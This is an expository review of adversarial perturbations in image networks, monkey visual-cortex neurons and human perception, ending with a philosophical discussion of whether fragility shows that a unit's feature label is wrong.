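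A unit's label can depend on which probing images are used, even if the images are unaltered. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) labelled the units of a ResNet-50 100 times, each time with a new random sample from a set of probing images. Network Dissection's labels were more consistent across samples than those of CLIP-Dissect, a newer method that chose more abstract and diverse concepts, probably because Network Dissection also uses the position of each concept in the image. Resampling can identify labels that depend on a few particular images, but it can't show how a unit would respond to a perturbed image.

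## How stable neurons in the primate visual cortex are

Most people would still see a bird in the attacked photographs that silenced VGG-16's "bird head" unit. This suggests that human visual neurons are much more stable than the units of an image network. Guo and colleagues tested this by attacking activity recorded from a monkey's visual cortex. The monkey's neurons were much more stable than the units of an ordinary network, but slightly less stable than those of adversarially trained networks.

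### What earlier recordings left open

Inferior temporal (IT) cortex is the last stage of the primate pathway for recognising objects, about six anatomical stages into the brain. Guo and colleagues treat it as the rough counterpart of the layer just before an image network's class scores. Neuroscientists have known for decades that many IT neurons respond most strongly to certain things, such as faces or hands, and that they largely continue to do so when the object moves or changes size.

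Few researchers still think of a single inferior temporal (IT) neuron as a pure detector of one kind of object. A newer view is that its response rises steadily along some axis of visual features. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports this pattern in 41% of recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the human brain, and 44% in the right. One fusiform channel followed an axis from natural to artificial objects.

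Earlier experiments mostly moved, resized or scrambled the objects, which changes many pixels by a large amount. They did not show how a neuron responds to images that differ only slightly. Adding random noise would not have shown this either, because its effects mostly cancel out, as they did in the linear unit. A neuron's response also varies each time the animal sees the same picture, so researchers have to repeat every image, and a recording session lasts only a few hours. They could try random perturbations for months without coming near the one that changes the response most, and they cannot find it directly because nobody can compute the gradient of a neuron in a living brain.

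### Searching with an animal in the loop

Guo and colleagues built a substitute network that they could search, and corrected it daily against the real neurons. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and added a layer that used its activations to predict the response at each of 21 recording sites in the monkey's IT cortex. A site is the spot beside one electrode, and its signal usually combines the activity of several nearby neurons.

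On the first day, the researchers took one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each site, they searched the substitute network for a perturbation that raised the predicted response and another that lowered it, and kept whichever had the larger predicted effect. The monkey then held its gaze still while the clean and perturbed images appeared in shuffled order, each for 100 milliseconds. The researchers counted the spikes (electrical pulses) at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appeared.

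After the session they retrained the whole substitute network on the responses to both kinds of image, so attacks that had failed on the real neurons helped to correct it. The next day they repeated the procedure with new photographs. The attacks improved over the six days. For perturbations of length 1, their effect on the neurons was 2.7 times as large on the last day as on the second. It was also much larger than the effect of random noise or of slightly blending the picture with one from another class.

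Measurement noise could make a neuron seem sensitive to a perturbation that does nothing, because two recordings of the same neuron will still differ and the average size of that difference will be above zero. Guo and colleagues therefore used the previous day's network to predict whether each perturbation would raise or lower the response, and they counted any change in the opposite direction as negative. Noise alone then averages to zero. Wrong predictions lead the method to underestimate how sensitive the neurons are.

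### How the neurons compared with network units

Relative to their ordinary variation between photographs, the IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units near the end of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two networks adversarially trained against perturbations of length 3.

The neurons' measured sensitivity is a lower bound, because the attacks were designed using an imperfect model of them. A better attack on the neurons could only make the robust networks look more stable by comparison. The model was itself a robust network, so the search may have missed weaknesses that the neurons have but such networks lack.

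At all 21 sites, the response shifted further as the perturbation grew from length 1 to length 10. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by less than one brightness step. People who tried to detect a perturbation of this size were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Guo and colleagues then tested the category labels that neuroscientists have long given to IT neurons. For each of 17 sites, they found the ImageNet categories that drew the strongest and weakest responses. They then searched for perturbations that would raise the site's response to photographs from a weak category, which for their example site was dogs. On average, a perturbation of length 4.0 (with a standard deviation of 1.6 between sites) made the site respond as strongly as it did to its preferred category. For the example site, a length of 2.5 was enough. At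 length 10, which is between six and seven brightness steps per pixel value, the perturbed images drove the sites to 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for the preferred categories. These images usually did not look like members of the preferred category.

Guo and colleagues conclude that an IT neuron's preference for a category is not stable under small changes to an image, and that "object detector" is therefore an inadequate description of the neuron. This seems right for labels that name a category, since a picture of a dog still shows a dog after a change of length 4. It is less clearly right for a neuron described by a feature axis. If the neuron responds to a certain kind of contour, the change may have added some of that contour to the picture.

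The experiment involved 21 sites in one monkey. The images appeared for a tenth of a second, and the spike count stopped before much of the brain's slower feedback could have affected it. The comparison also treats IT cortex as the counterpart of a network's next-to-last layer. Choosing a different layer could change the ranking, especially because the gap between the neurons and the robust units was small.

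### Moving one site while its neighbours stay put

A perturbation that excites one site might be exciting the whole region. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to change activity at chosen sites without changing it at others. The group, which shares a senior researcher with Guo's, ran six experiments on three monkeys using a two-day version of the method.

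On the first day they recorded the responses of about ten sites to at least 10,000 photographs, and overnight they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to these responses. They then searched for changes to new photographs that would raise the predicted response at the target site, penalising predicted changes at the other sites beyond a small allowance. On the second day they showed the clean and altered photographs about 40 times each.

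The table gives their three detailed examples, all from one group of seven sites and the same 50 photographs.

| Target site | Range on clean photographs (spikes per second) | Average on altered photographs | Average shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5 |

At the first two sites, the average altered photograph drew a stronger response than any clean one. At the third, the response was near the top of the site's ordinary range. Responses at the other sites in the group, including the two targeted in the other examples, typically changed by close to zero, so the perturbations did not simply excite the whole region.

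These are favourable examples, because the researchers chose sites whose responses were not strongly correlated. They also tested targets that required raising the responses of several sites together. Over four such experiments, the average shift was 2.7 standard deviations, and the intended effect was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects. Some side effects seem unavoidable, because the researchers found no perturbation that moved the target when they required the fitted network to allow no side effects.

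The changes had to be designed for each photograph. The fitted network predicted that adding the same perturbation to every image would have no net effect on average. This is expected if each neuron's most sensitive direction depends on the image, as it does in nonlinear artificial networks. The method still worked on rapid sequences of cropped scenes that imitated natural eye movements, with a typical shift of 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 in the usual laboratory setting.

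Gaziv and colleagues call the alterations nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by looking at the images and did not test it on observers. Their search objective also did not limit the size of the change. The result is good evidence that subtle changes can target one site, but it does not add a point to Guo and colleagues' curve of sensitivity against perturbation size.

### Good predictors can be poor controllers

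Both groups used adversarially trained networks to design their images. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this choice matters. They recorded from face-selective parts of IT cortex and fitted a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one to the same neurons. The networks were about equally good at predicting responses to new photographs.

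The researchers then started with ten photographs for each of the five most reliable sites. They used each network to make 11 versions of every photograph, intended to move the site's response in even steps from below its original level to above it. They showed these images to the monkey the next day. The correlation between intended and actual responses averaged 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network's images tended to emphasise whole face contours, while the standard network's images emphasised local textures such as hair and fur.

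Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger comparison with a similar result. It covered five macaques and ten networks, with recordings from IT cortex and two earlier visual areas. Most of the networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones were consistently better at steering the neurons.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose an image has two features. Across photographs, the first has a standard deviation of 1, and the second, a fine pattern, has a standard deviation of 0.01. The neuron responds only to the first feature, so its true weights are (1, 0), but a model fitted to noisy recordings has weights of (1, 3).

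On ordinary photographs, the mistaken weight adds an error of about 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, against a typical variation of 1, so the model predicts the neuron's response almost perfectly. But to design an image that excites the neuron, the researcher changes the image in the direction of the model's weights, and most of that change goes into the fine pattern. For a change of length 1, the model predicts a rise of √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2, but the neuron's response rises by 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, a tenth as much.

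The same model would correctly predict the effect of an image designed with better weights, because such an image changes only the first feature. Wang and colleagues report that some networks behave this way. Images made with these networks don't drive neurons, but the networks can predict which images made with other networks will. Networks that fail to control neurons also tend to produce fine, high-frequency patterns, as the theory predicts.

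So a standard network can fit the brain's responses to photographs while depending on patterns that the neurons ignore.

### Fragile models of the brain are not fragile brains

McNeal and Ratan Murty studied the same problem with human brain scans in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*. They used scans of four people looking at 1,000 photographs and concentrated on three regions that respond most to faces, bodies and scenes, respectively. They fitted 14 standard networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50 to these data.

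The standard networks predicted the scans about equally well, but they differed widely in how far a perturbation of length 5 could move their predictions. In one example, a barely visible change to a photograph of a face pushed the predicted response of the face region far outside its normal range, while a shuffled version of that change had almost no effect. A perturbation designed for one standard network had little effect on the others, so the networks were sensitive to different patterns even though their predictions for ordinary photographs agreed. Perturbations designed for robust networks transferred better. When the researchers allowed larger perturbations, those designed for robust networks made a picture look more like a face or less like one, whereas those designed for standard networks still looked like noise.

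McNeal and Ratan Murty show that equally accurate models of the brain can be very different, but they tested the altered images only on models and did not measure how steady the brain is. They consider the standard models' fragility a clear departure from the brain because they assume that brain responses are robust to small, irrelevant changes. The monkey recordings weaken that assumption, since a perturbation of length 4 was enough, on average, to overturn an IT site's preference. The standard models may still be wrong, because each point in a brain scan combines the activity of a great many neurons and could be much steadier than a single site. Settling this would require scanning people while they look at the perturbed images.

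*Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested how well a standard and a robust network predict activity in the human auditory cortex, and its results follow the pattern in vision. The two networks were almost indistinguishable on natural sounds. On sounds chosen to make models disagree, the robust network's predictions stayed accurate, while the standard network's accuracy fell to near zero. However, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI* found that adversarial training made models of brain scans somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

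### How steady perception could rest on sensitive neurons

It is puzzling that people seem to see so reliably if single IT sites are this sensitive. Guo and colleagues suggest that perception may be less robust than it appears, which only experiments on human judgement can establish. They also suggest that some unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the population of IT neurons or in the areas that receive their output.

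The simplest such mechanism is pooling. Suppose that 100 neurons respond in the same way to ordinary pictures and that a later area averages their responses. A perturbation designed for one neuron moves it by three standard deviations and leaves the others alone, so the average moves by only 0.03. An attacker who knew the whole circuit would target the average. But if each neuron is most sensitive to a different pattern of pixels, and these patterns are at right angles, the attacker has to spread a perturbation of the same length across 100 patterns. Each neuron, and therefore the average, then moves by 3/√100 = 0.3 standard deviations. If all the neurons were most sensitive to the same pattern, pooling would not help, and the average would move by three standard deviations.

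This arithmetic also applies to the recordings. If an electrode picked up several neurons with similar preferences but different weak points, they would look more stable together than each one is alone.

Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that nearby sites have at least partly different weak points, since a perturbation could change one site's response without changing the others'. But their search was designed to find such perturbations, and they tested only around ten sites at a time in a region with roughly ten million neurons. Pooling across many units doesn't guarantee stability either, since a standard ResNet-50 computes its class scores from about 2,000 units and tiny perturbations still change its answers.

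Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, trained a simple classifier to tell human faces from monkey faces using the combined responses of face-selective IT neurons in two monkeys. The classifier was right about 98% of the time on unaltered pictures. The researchers then altered human faces to make the neurons respond as if to monkey faces. The changes were roughly 21 to 43 in length, much larger than Guo and colleagues' perturbations, and most were easy to see.

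Even with the largest changes, the best method made the classifier mistake only 21% of the human faces for monkey faces. Yuan and colleagues' estimates imply that fooling it half the time would take a change of length about 49, beyond the range they tested. The image networks in the same study were fooled half the time at a length of about 2.2. Images designed to fool those networks had almost no effect on the neurons. For example, when noise patterns were altered this way to register as faces, 0.6% did, compared with 0.4% of unaltered noise patterns.

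The population needed a change of length 49, compared with 4 for the single site. Pooling would predict that a population is steadier, but much of the gap could come from weaker attacks on the population. Yuan and colleagues fitted a standard network to 22 neurons and did not retrain it on its failures. Their best method translated the face into a monkey's with a separate image-generating network, without using the neurons' responses. The goals also differed, and exciting one site is easier than making a whole population produce the pattern for another species.

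Noise in the neurons could hide small shifts. Gaziv and colleagues accepted sites whose responses to two showings of the same pictures had a correlation of at least 0.3. At that minimum, the random variation between showings is about 1.5 times as large as the ordinary variation between pictures. If a perturbation moved such a site's response by one ordinary standard deviation, a single viewing would not be enough to distinguish the change from noise. A shift of 3.5 standard deviations would be more than twice the noise and much easier to detect. Noise does not change the average shift, so an area that pools many affected neurons could still recover it.

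Averaging over time may also help, because the eyes move several times a second and each movement gives the brain a different image. Gaziv and colleagues found that the side effects of their perturbations pointed in different directions for different images. Averaging over five to ten images, or one to two seconds of viewing, nearly doubled the ratio of intended effect to side effects. A brain area that adds up evidence over that long would therefore average out much of the side effects but keep the intended effect, because the researchers had redesigned the perturbation for every image. Eye movements should offer more protection against a perturbation made for a single view.

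Longer viewing also leaves time for feedback from other parts of the brain. Wehrheim and Kar (2026) report in *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout of the Ventral* that switching off an area at the front of the brain makes objects harder to decode from IT activity, and that this area refines IT's representation of difficult images. Feedback might correct a perturbed response in the same way, but nobody in these studies tested that. Gaziv and colleagues leave open whether changing the responses of IT neurons in this way changes what an animal or a person reports seeing, a question for future experiments.

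## How small image changes affect human judgement

Researchers studying how small image changes affect human judgement have to distinguish three questions: whether people can see the change, whether it sways them when they have to choose between two answers, and whether it alters what they take the object to be. The answers can differ. For example, people may notice a faint speckle on a photograph of a dog without doubting that it shows a dog.

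Whether people can see a change depends mostly on its size. In the test by Guo and colleagues, people could not detect a perturbation of length 1. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) left one set of attacked images out of the brain-scanning study in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* because people could hardly tell them from the originals. Some well-known attacks are too small to change any pixel on an ordinary screen. If people don't respond to those attacks, it may be because of the limits of their eyes or monitors rather than how they recognise objects.

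### Choosing after a glimpse

Researchers who want to fool human vision usually make images that fool networks and hope that they also fool people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten image networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also made each network's input blurrier away from the centre, as it is in human vision. They changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, enough for people to notice.

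The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns. They then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. People make mistakes after such a short glimpse even when the image is unaltered, which makes a small additional effect easier to measure.

Any noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down and added it to the same photograph. The flipped version has the same size and texture, but its details no longer line up with the animal's edges and fur. On two networks that were not used to make the perturbations, the originals succeeded 57–89% of the time, while the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

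People also made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) presents the same experiment again and gives a 95% interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference in error rates.

Flipping does not rule out every other explanation, because a perturbation designed for a photograph of a dog may happen to cover the parts that distinguish dogs from cats, while the flipped one covers something else. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included images for which both answers were wrong. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between "dog" and "cat". Hiding part of an aeroplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog", but people chose the attack's target more often than chance for all three pairs of answers.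 These perturbations were slightly larger, at 40 brightness steps.

The effect on errors shrinks when people can take their time. In a version of the cat and dog test without a time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people misjudged 13.5% of the perturbed images and 8.9% of the flipped ones. They accept that the perturbations may have hidden useful detail, which could explain part of the original result.

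### Choosing with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, with no time limit. They showed people two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side, for example of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. The omelette itself gave no reason to choose either version, so even a faint influence from the perturbation could show up in the answers.

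They ran three experiments of this kind, with 389, 396 and 389 people. The last column of the table gives 95% intervals for how much more often than chance people made the choice the networks predicted, in percentage points.

| The two versions | Possible weakness | Lean towards the networks' answer |
|---|---|---|
| One perturbed to look more like its true class, one to look less like it | One version may simply be sharper | 3–5 |
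| One perturbed towards another class, one with the same perturbation flipped left to right | One version may look more distorted | 5–7 |
| One perturbed towards another class, one towards a third class | The question may seem meaningless | 5–7 |

The best evidence comes from the comparison between two wrong classes. People saw the same pair of images and had to pick either the more cat-like one or, for example, the more truck-like one. Their preference depended on which question they were asked, which would not have happened if they had just been choosing the sharper or less distorted image.

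The effect on people was weakest for the smallest perturbations. At 2 brightness steps, people's choices in this comparison agreed with the attack 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations agreed with the attack 85.3% of the time. Images that swayed such networks more also tended to sway people more, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.29).

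A perturbation can bias people's choices between two versions of a picture without making anyone believe that they are looking at a cat. Both versions show an omelette, so neither answer is a mistake. Suppose a person's comparison of the two versions varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. A perturbation that shifts the comparison by only 0.05 is then enough to produce 52% agreement. Now suppose the same person must say whether a single picture shows an omelette or a cat, and the evidence for "omelette" leads by 3 on the same scale. The same shift reduces this lead to 2.95, which raises the error rate from 0.14% to 0.16%.

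People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images, even images altered by 16 brightness steps. The comparison task can therefore detect influences too weak to change what people call an object.

The type of network used to make the perturbations also matters. In a further experiment, people chose between perturbations made with vision transformers and with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They clearly preferred the transformers' versions as examples of the target class. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people slightly favoured whichever version had the stronger edges. This suggests that people are swayed partly by faint but visible structure.

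### Looking like something and looking to be it

People can also guess how a network will label an image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed about 200 people 48 abstract patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, people chose between the network's label and a label taken from another pattern. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

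The instructions asked people to think like a machine, which might have encouraged them to reason about the machine instead of reporting what they saw. But when the researchers asked "What is this?" and offered all 48 labels, people still chose the network's label more often than chance for 81% of the patterns.

Zhou and Firestone explain this by distinguishing looking like something from looking to be it. A cloud can look like a dog, but nobody thinks it is one. An image classifier's output can't show this difference, because it is always whichever of the available labels fits best. The answer of a person who has to choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel" can't show it either, so agreement in this task doesn't show that people and networks recognise objects in the same way.

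Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could guess the network's answer when an attack makes tiny changes across a whole photograph. Later results from Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people can do something similar, but barely. Their participants compared two versions of an image directly, which is easier than finding a hidden "cat" in a single image.

### Changing the reported category

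Perturbations made with robust networks can change what people say a picture shows. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* ("ANN" stands for artificial neural network), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used standard and robust (adversarially trained) ResNet-50 networks to alter photographs from nine classes of animal. They showed 119 people a series of images, one at a time for 200 milliseconds each, and asked them to choose one of the nine classes for each image.

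With perturbations of length 30 from the most effective robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from a standard network had almost no effect. Blending in a photograph of the target class did not work at this size either.

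The effect was similar at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on a very short glimpse. It also occurred when Gaziv and colleagues started from miscellaneous photographs instead of animal pictures, with people choosing the intended class 55% of the time. They call these nearby images "wormholes", because a small change in the pixels shifts a person's judgement from one category to a very different one.

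People who label an image differently after it has been altered may not have made a mistake. If an altered photograph of a dog now contains a recognisable cat, "cat" may be a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues ask whether their changes fooled people or turned the picture into one of a different class. People with more time generally still saw the original object, which suggests that the picture's class had not changed. Gaziv and colleagues had no similar check.

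The studies limit perturbations in different ways, but the root-mean-square change per pixel value puts them on one scale. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a perturbation of length L has a root-mean-square change of

255 × L/√150,528 ≈ 0.66L brightness steps.

A per-pixel limit of ε steps allows a root-mean-square change of at most ε.

| Study | Root-mean-square change, in brightness steps | Viewing time | Effect |
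|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest | At most 2 | Unlimited | 52% of choices between two versions agreed with the attack |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest | At most 16 | Unlimited | People made few errors in classifying single images |
| Gaziv and colleagues | About 20 | 200 ms | About 90% of answers left the original class |
| Elsayed and colleagues | At most 32 | 63–71 ms | Errors were 4–9 points more common than with flipped perturbations |

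Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations affected people's judgements by far the most, although they were not the largest. One reason may be that a limit on length lets the search concentrate its changes in part of the image. A change of length 30 confined to a quarter of the image would alter the pixel values there by about 39 steps. But perturbations made with the standard network had the same limit and hardly affected people, so the kind of change matters as well as its size.

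### What would count as an adversarial example for people

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue that none of the evidence they had seen showed that people have adversarial examples. They want to apply the same definition to people that researchers use for networks. Under that definition, an attacker should be able to take any photograph that people recognise, such as a bunch of bananas, and make a tiny perturbation that leads people to choose any other class the attacker picks, such as "crocodile".

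Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no tiny perturbation can make people call a picture of bananas a crocodile, because people rely heavily on shape, which such a perturbation cannot change much. They call this the crocodile conjecture and say that they would love to be proven wrong. They limit the perturbation to 1% of the brightness range per pixel value, or about 2.5 steps, which is enough to make a standard ResNet-50 call the bananas a crocodile. In their test, people would look directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and then choose between "banana" and "crocodile".

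Under this definition, hard or ambiguous pictures and visual illusions do not count, because each depends on a particular image, while an attack on a network can start from almost any photograph. Wichmann and Geirhos also object to treating the results of Elsayed and colleagues as human adversarial examples. People in that experiment chose correctly only about 75% of the time even on clean images, the pairs of classes were similar, and the pictures extended far beyond the centre of vision.

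Elsayed and colleagues had used a broader definition, under which an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake. They reject the requirement that the change be imperceptible. A perturbation that changes a person's answer by changing what the person sees is perceptible, so that requirement would rule out human adversarial examples by definition. Errors after a brief glimpse count under their definition. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but the stricter test is better for deciding whether people share the weakness that makes networks so easy to attack.

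Studies by Veerabadran and colleagues and by Gaziv and colleagues each meet part of the standard, though neither set out to answer this criticism. Veerabadran and colleagues found an effect at 2 brightness steps with unlimited viewing, but only on which of two versions of an image people preferred. Gaziv and colleagues changed the class people reported for single images at the centre of gaze, but with much larger perturbations. Perturbations from their best network had to reach a length of about 9 before people chose the target class in more than 10% of trials, whereas a limit of 1% per pixel value allows a length of at most 3.9 for images of this size.

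The conjecture has not been refuted, although an image change of length about 4 was enough, on average, to overturn the category preference of a site in a monkey's IT cortex. It has not been tested very strongly, because every attack on people has used a network as a substitute for the brain. Elsayed and colleagues point out that people with enough time may be more robust, perhaps because of feedback in the brain, or they may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that networks cannot find.

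Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it makes mistakes on randomly noisy images. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel value, about 25 brightness steps, makes a person misname a photograph 1% of the time, and that a flat boundary separates correctly named images from the others. The noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, including straight towards the boundary, so for 1% of noisy copies to cross it, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, or a distance of 0.23. That is less than a quarter of the length that people failed to detect in Guo and colleagues' test.

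The calculation shows that people's resistance to random noise is weak evidence against the existence of such a perturbation. It does not show that one exists, because the boundary for human vision may be strongly curved and some of the errors may come from lapses of attention.

### Different images that a network treats as the same

A robust network can still fail to respond to large changes that matter to people. For example, a unit that measures average brightness is very stable under small perturbations, but it responds the same way to a photograph of a dog and a blank grey card of equal average brightness.

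In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for images that a network treats as the same but people do not. They recorded a network's activations for a photograph at one layer, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations there. Every later layer works from those activations, so the network also gave both images the same label. The researchers call the new image a model metamer, after metamers in colour vision, which are physically different colours that look identical to people.

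People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For ten standard image networks, they recognised fewer of the metamers matched to later layers. At the last layers, many metamers looked like noise and accuracy was close to chance. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for speech networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise to listeners.

Adversarial training made the metamers much easier for people to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. This fits the finding that images synthesised from robust networks look more familiar. But people still recognised late-layer metamers less well than ordinary photographs.

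More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of the network AlexNet that resisted attacks equally well. One blurs its internal maps slightly before shrinking them, and people recognised its metamers much more often than those of the other, whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex. They conclude that something in adversarial training other than robustness makes metamers recognisable. The comparison between the two versions supports this, but 25 networks are too few to rule out a moderate link.

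Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from differences in what each network ignores, rather than from a single difference between people and machines. People might have similar quirks, but testing for them in the same way would require access to the activity inside a person's visual system.

### Robust networks that disagree with people

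Reznik and colleagues tested directly whether robust networks sort images as people do. For pairs of the four robust classifiers described earlier, they searched for images on which the two would confidently disagree. One might classify an image as a lion and the other as a race car. They searched through the inputs of an image generator so that the images would contain object-like forms instead of noise. They made 1,008 of these images and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

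Each of the four classifiers predicted individual people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time on images built to make it disagree with another classifier. People weren't just guessing, because the majority choice of the others who saw the same image predicted their choices 85.0–86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers agreed with them only about half the time.

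The design explains part of this result. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so each human choice agreed with exactly one of them, and the four scores had to average about 50%. Individual scores could still have been far from 50%. In a simulation where one of the classifiers matched human judgement, that classifier scored 85.5–87.9%. The result therefore shows that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to human judgement than the others.

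Networks that the search did not target give a fairer estimate of the general gap. When each of the four classifiers was tested on images built to divide the other three, it agreed with people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. Seventeen other robust networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people noticeably more often. The gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, because every image in the test came from a search for disagreement between robust classifiers.

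These classifiers were adversarially trained with a limit of 4/255 per pixel value, which covers perturbations of length 6.1 at most. Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. Most of the space between photographs therefore lies outside the region that the training makes stable, and the robustness requirement does not specify where one category should end and another begin. People nevertheless sorted many images from that space consistently.

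This is compatible with the success of Gaziv and colleagues in changing people's answers. They used a robust network to change images towards a class such as "cat" and tested whether people would see that class too, whereas Reznik and colleagues looked for images that robust networks classify differently from one another. A network can share enough with human vision to be useful for shifting people's answers towards a new category and still have many of its category boundaries in different places. Even in the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, about 40% of people's answers did not match the target class.

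## Whether fragility shows that a feature's label is wrong

Suppose a unit in an image network has the label "dog". It responds to dogs in thousands of ordinary photographs and to very little else. Somebody then alters a photograph of a ship so slightly that people can't see the difference, and the unit responds as strongly as it would to a spaniel. The case against the label takes three lines:

1. The label "dog" describes what makes the unit respond.
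2. The unit responded to a photograph that contains no dog.
3. Therefore the label is false.

Dong and colleagues reasoned roughly like this about the "bird head" unit, and Guo and colleagues about neurons in IT cortex. The conclusion follows only if the label means that only dogs ever make the unit respond, and few people who label units mean that. If "dog" is just a prediction about ordinary photographs, the altered ship shows that the prediction fails for one image, which somebody had to search for.

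That defence works, but it gives up an important use of labels, which is to explain what a network did, as in "it answered 'kennel' because it detected a dog". This explanation is a claim about what the unit represents, and the altered ship seems to count against it. Anyone who wants to keep the claim has to show that a unit can represent dogs and still be wrong about a particular picture.

### Fly, or fly and pellet?

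Philosophers have had the same problem in explaining what mental states represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a crude causal theory, on which a mental state represents cats if cats always cause it. If Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat, a fox has caused the state, so under this theory the state must mean "cat or small fox", and Joan is right. Every mistake would count as a correct judgement in the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

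The standard example is a frog, which darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things and mostly catches flies. It also snaps at a dark pellet flicked past it. If the state in the frog's brain means "fly", the pellet has fooled the frog, but if it means "fly or pellet", the frog has made no mistake. Similarly, the unit's label could be either "dog" or "dog or altered ship".

The longer label is a poor one, even though it fits every response so far. It doesn't help predict how the unit will respond to the next altered photograph, which might show a teapot. It also can't explain the network's error, because under that label the unit would have correctly detected an altered ship. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation, including one for machine learning, has to deal with this problem.

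Fodor's own solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls asymmetric dependency, is that mistakes depend on correct cases but not the other way round. Pellets set off the "fly" state only because flies do, but flies would set it off even if pellets did not. Whether the dog unit's label passes this test depends on how the attack works. If the attack exploits interference between overlapping directions, the overlap could in principle be removed without losing the response to dogs, so the label "dog" holds. But the attack may instead add a faint texture that usually accompanies dogs, and the unit may use that texture to detect real dogs. Cutting the unit's link to the texture would then weaken its response to dogs too, so the dependence would run both ways.

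### What the response is for

Other theories explain representation in terms of function. For Fred Dretske, to represent something is to have the *function* of indicating it. A state indicates oxygen-free mud only if the mud is there, but it can represent the mud when there is none, because things can fail to perform their functions.

Dretske illustrated a difficulty with this using bacteria that live in oxygen-free mud on the sea floor. Tiny internal magnets guide them down towards the mud, but a person holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, the bacteria seem to have made a mistake. But the magnets' function might equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly.

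Ordinary training leaves the dog unit in the same position. Visible dogs and faint dog-related patterns occur together in the training photographs, and responding to either helps the network give the right answer. Dretske's solution was that if an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, its state cannot represent a fixed list of cues. Philosophers dispute whether this works, but it suggests why adversarial training matters here. Adversarial training shows the network dogs whose faint patterns point to another class and still rewards the answer "dog". After such training, there is a better case that a unit's function is to indicate dogs, at least for perturbations of the size used.

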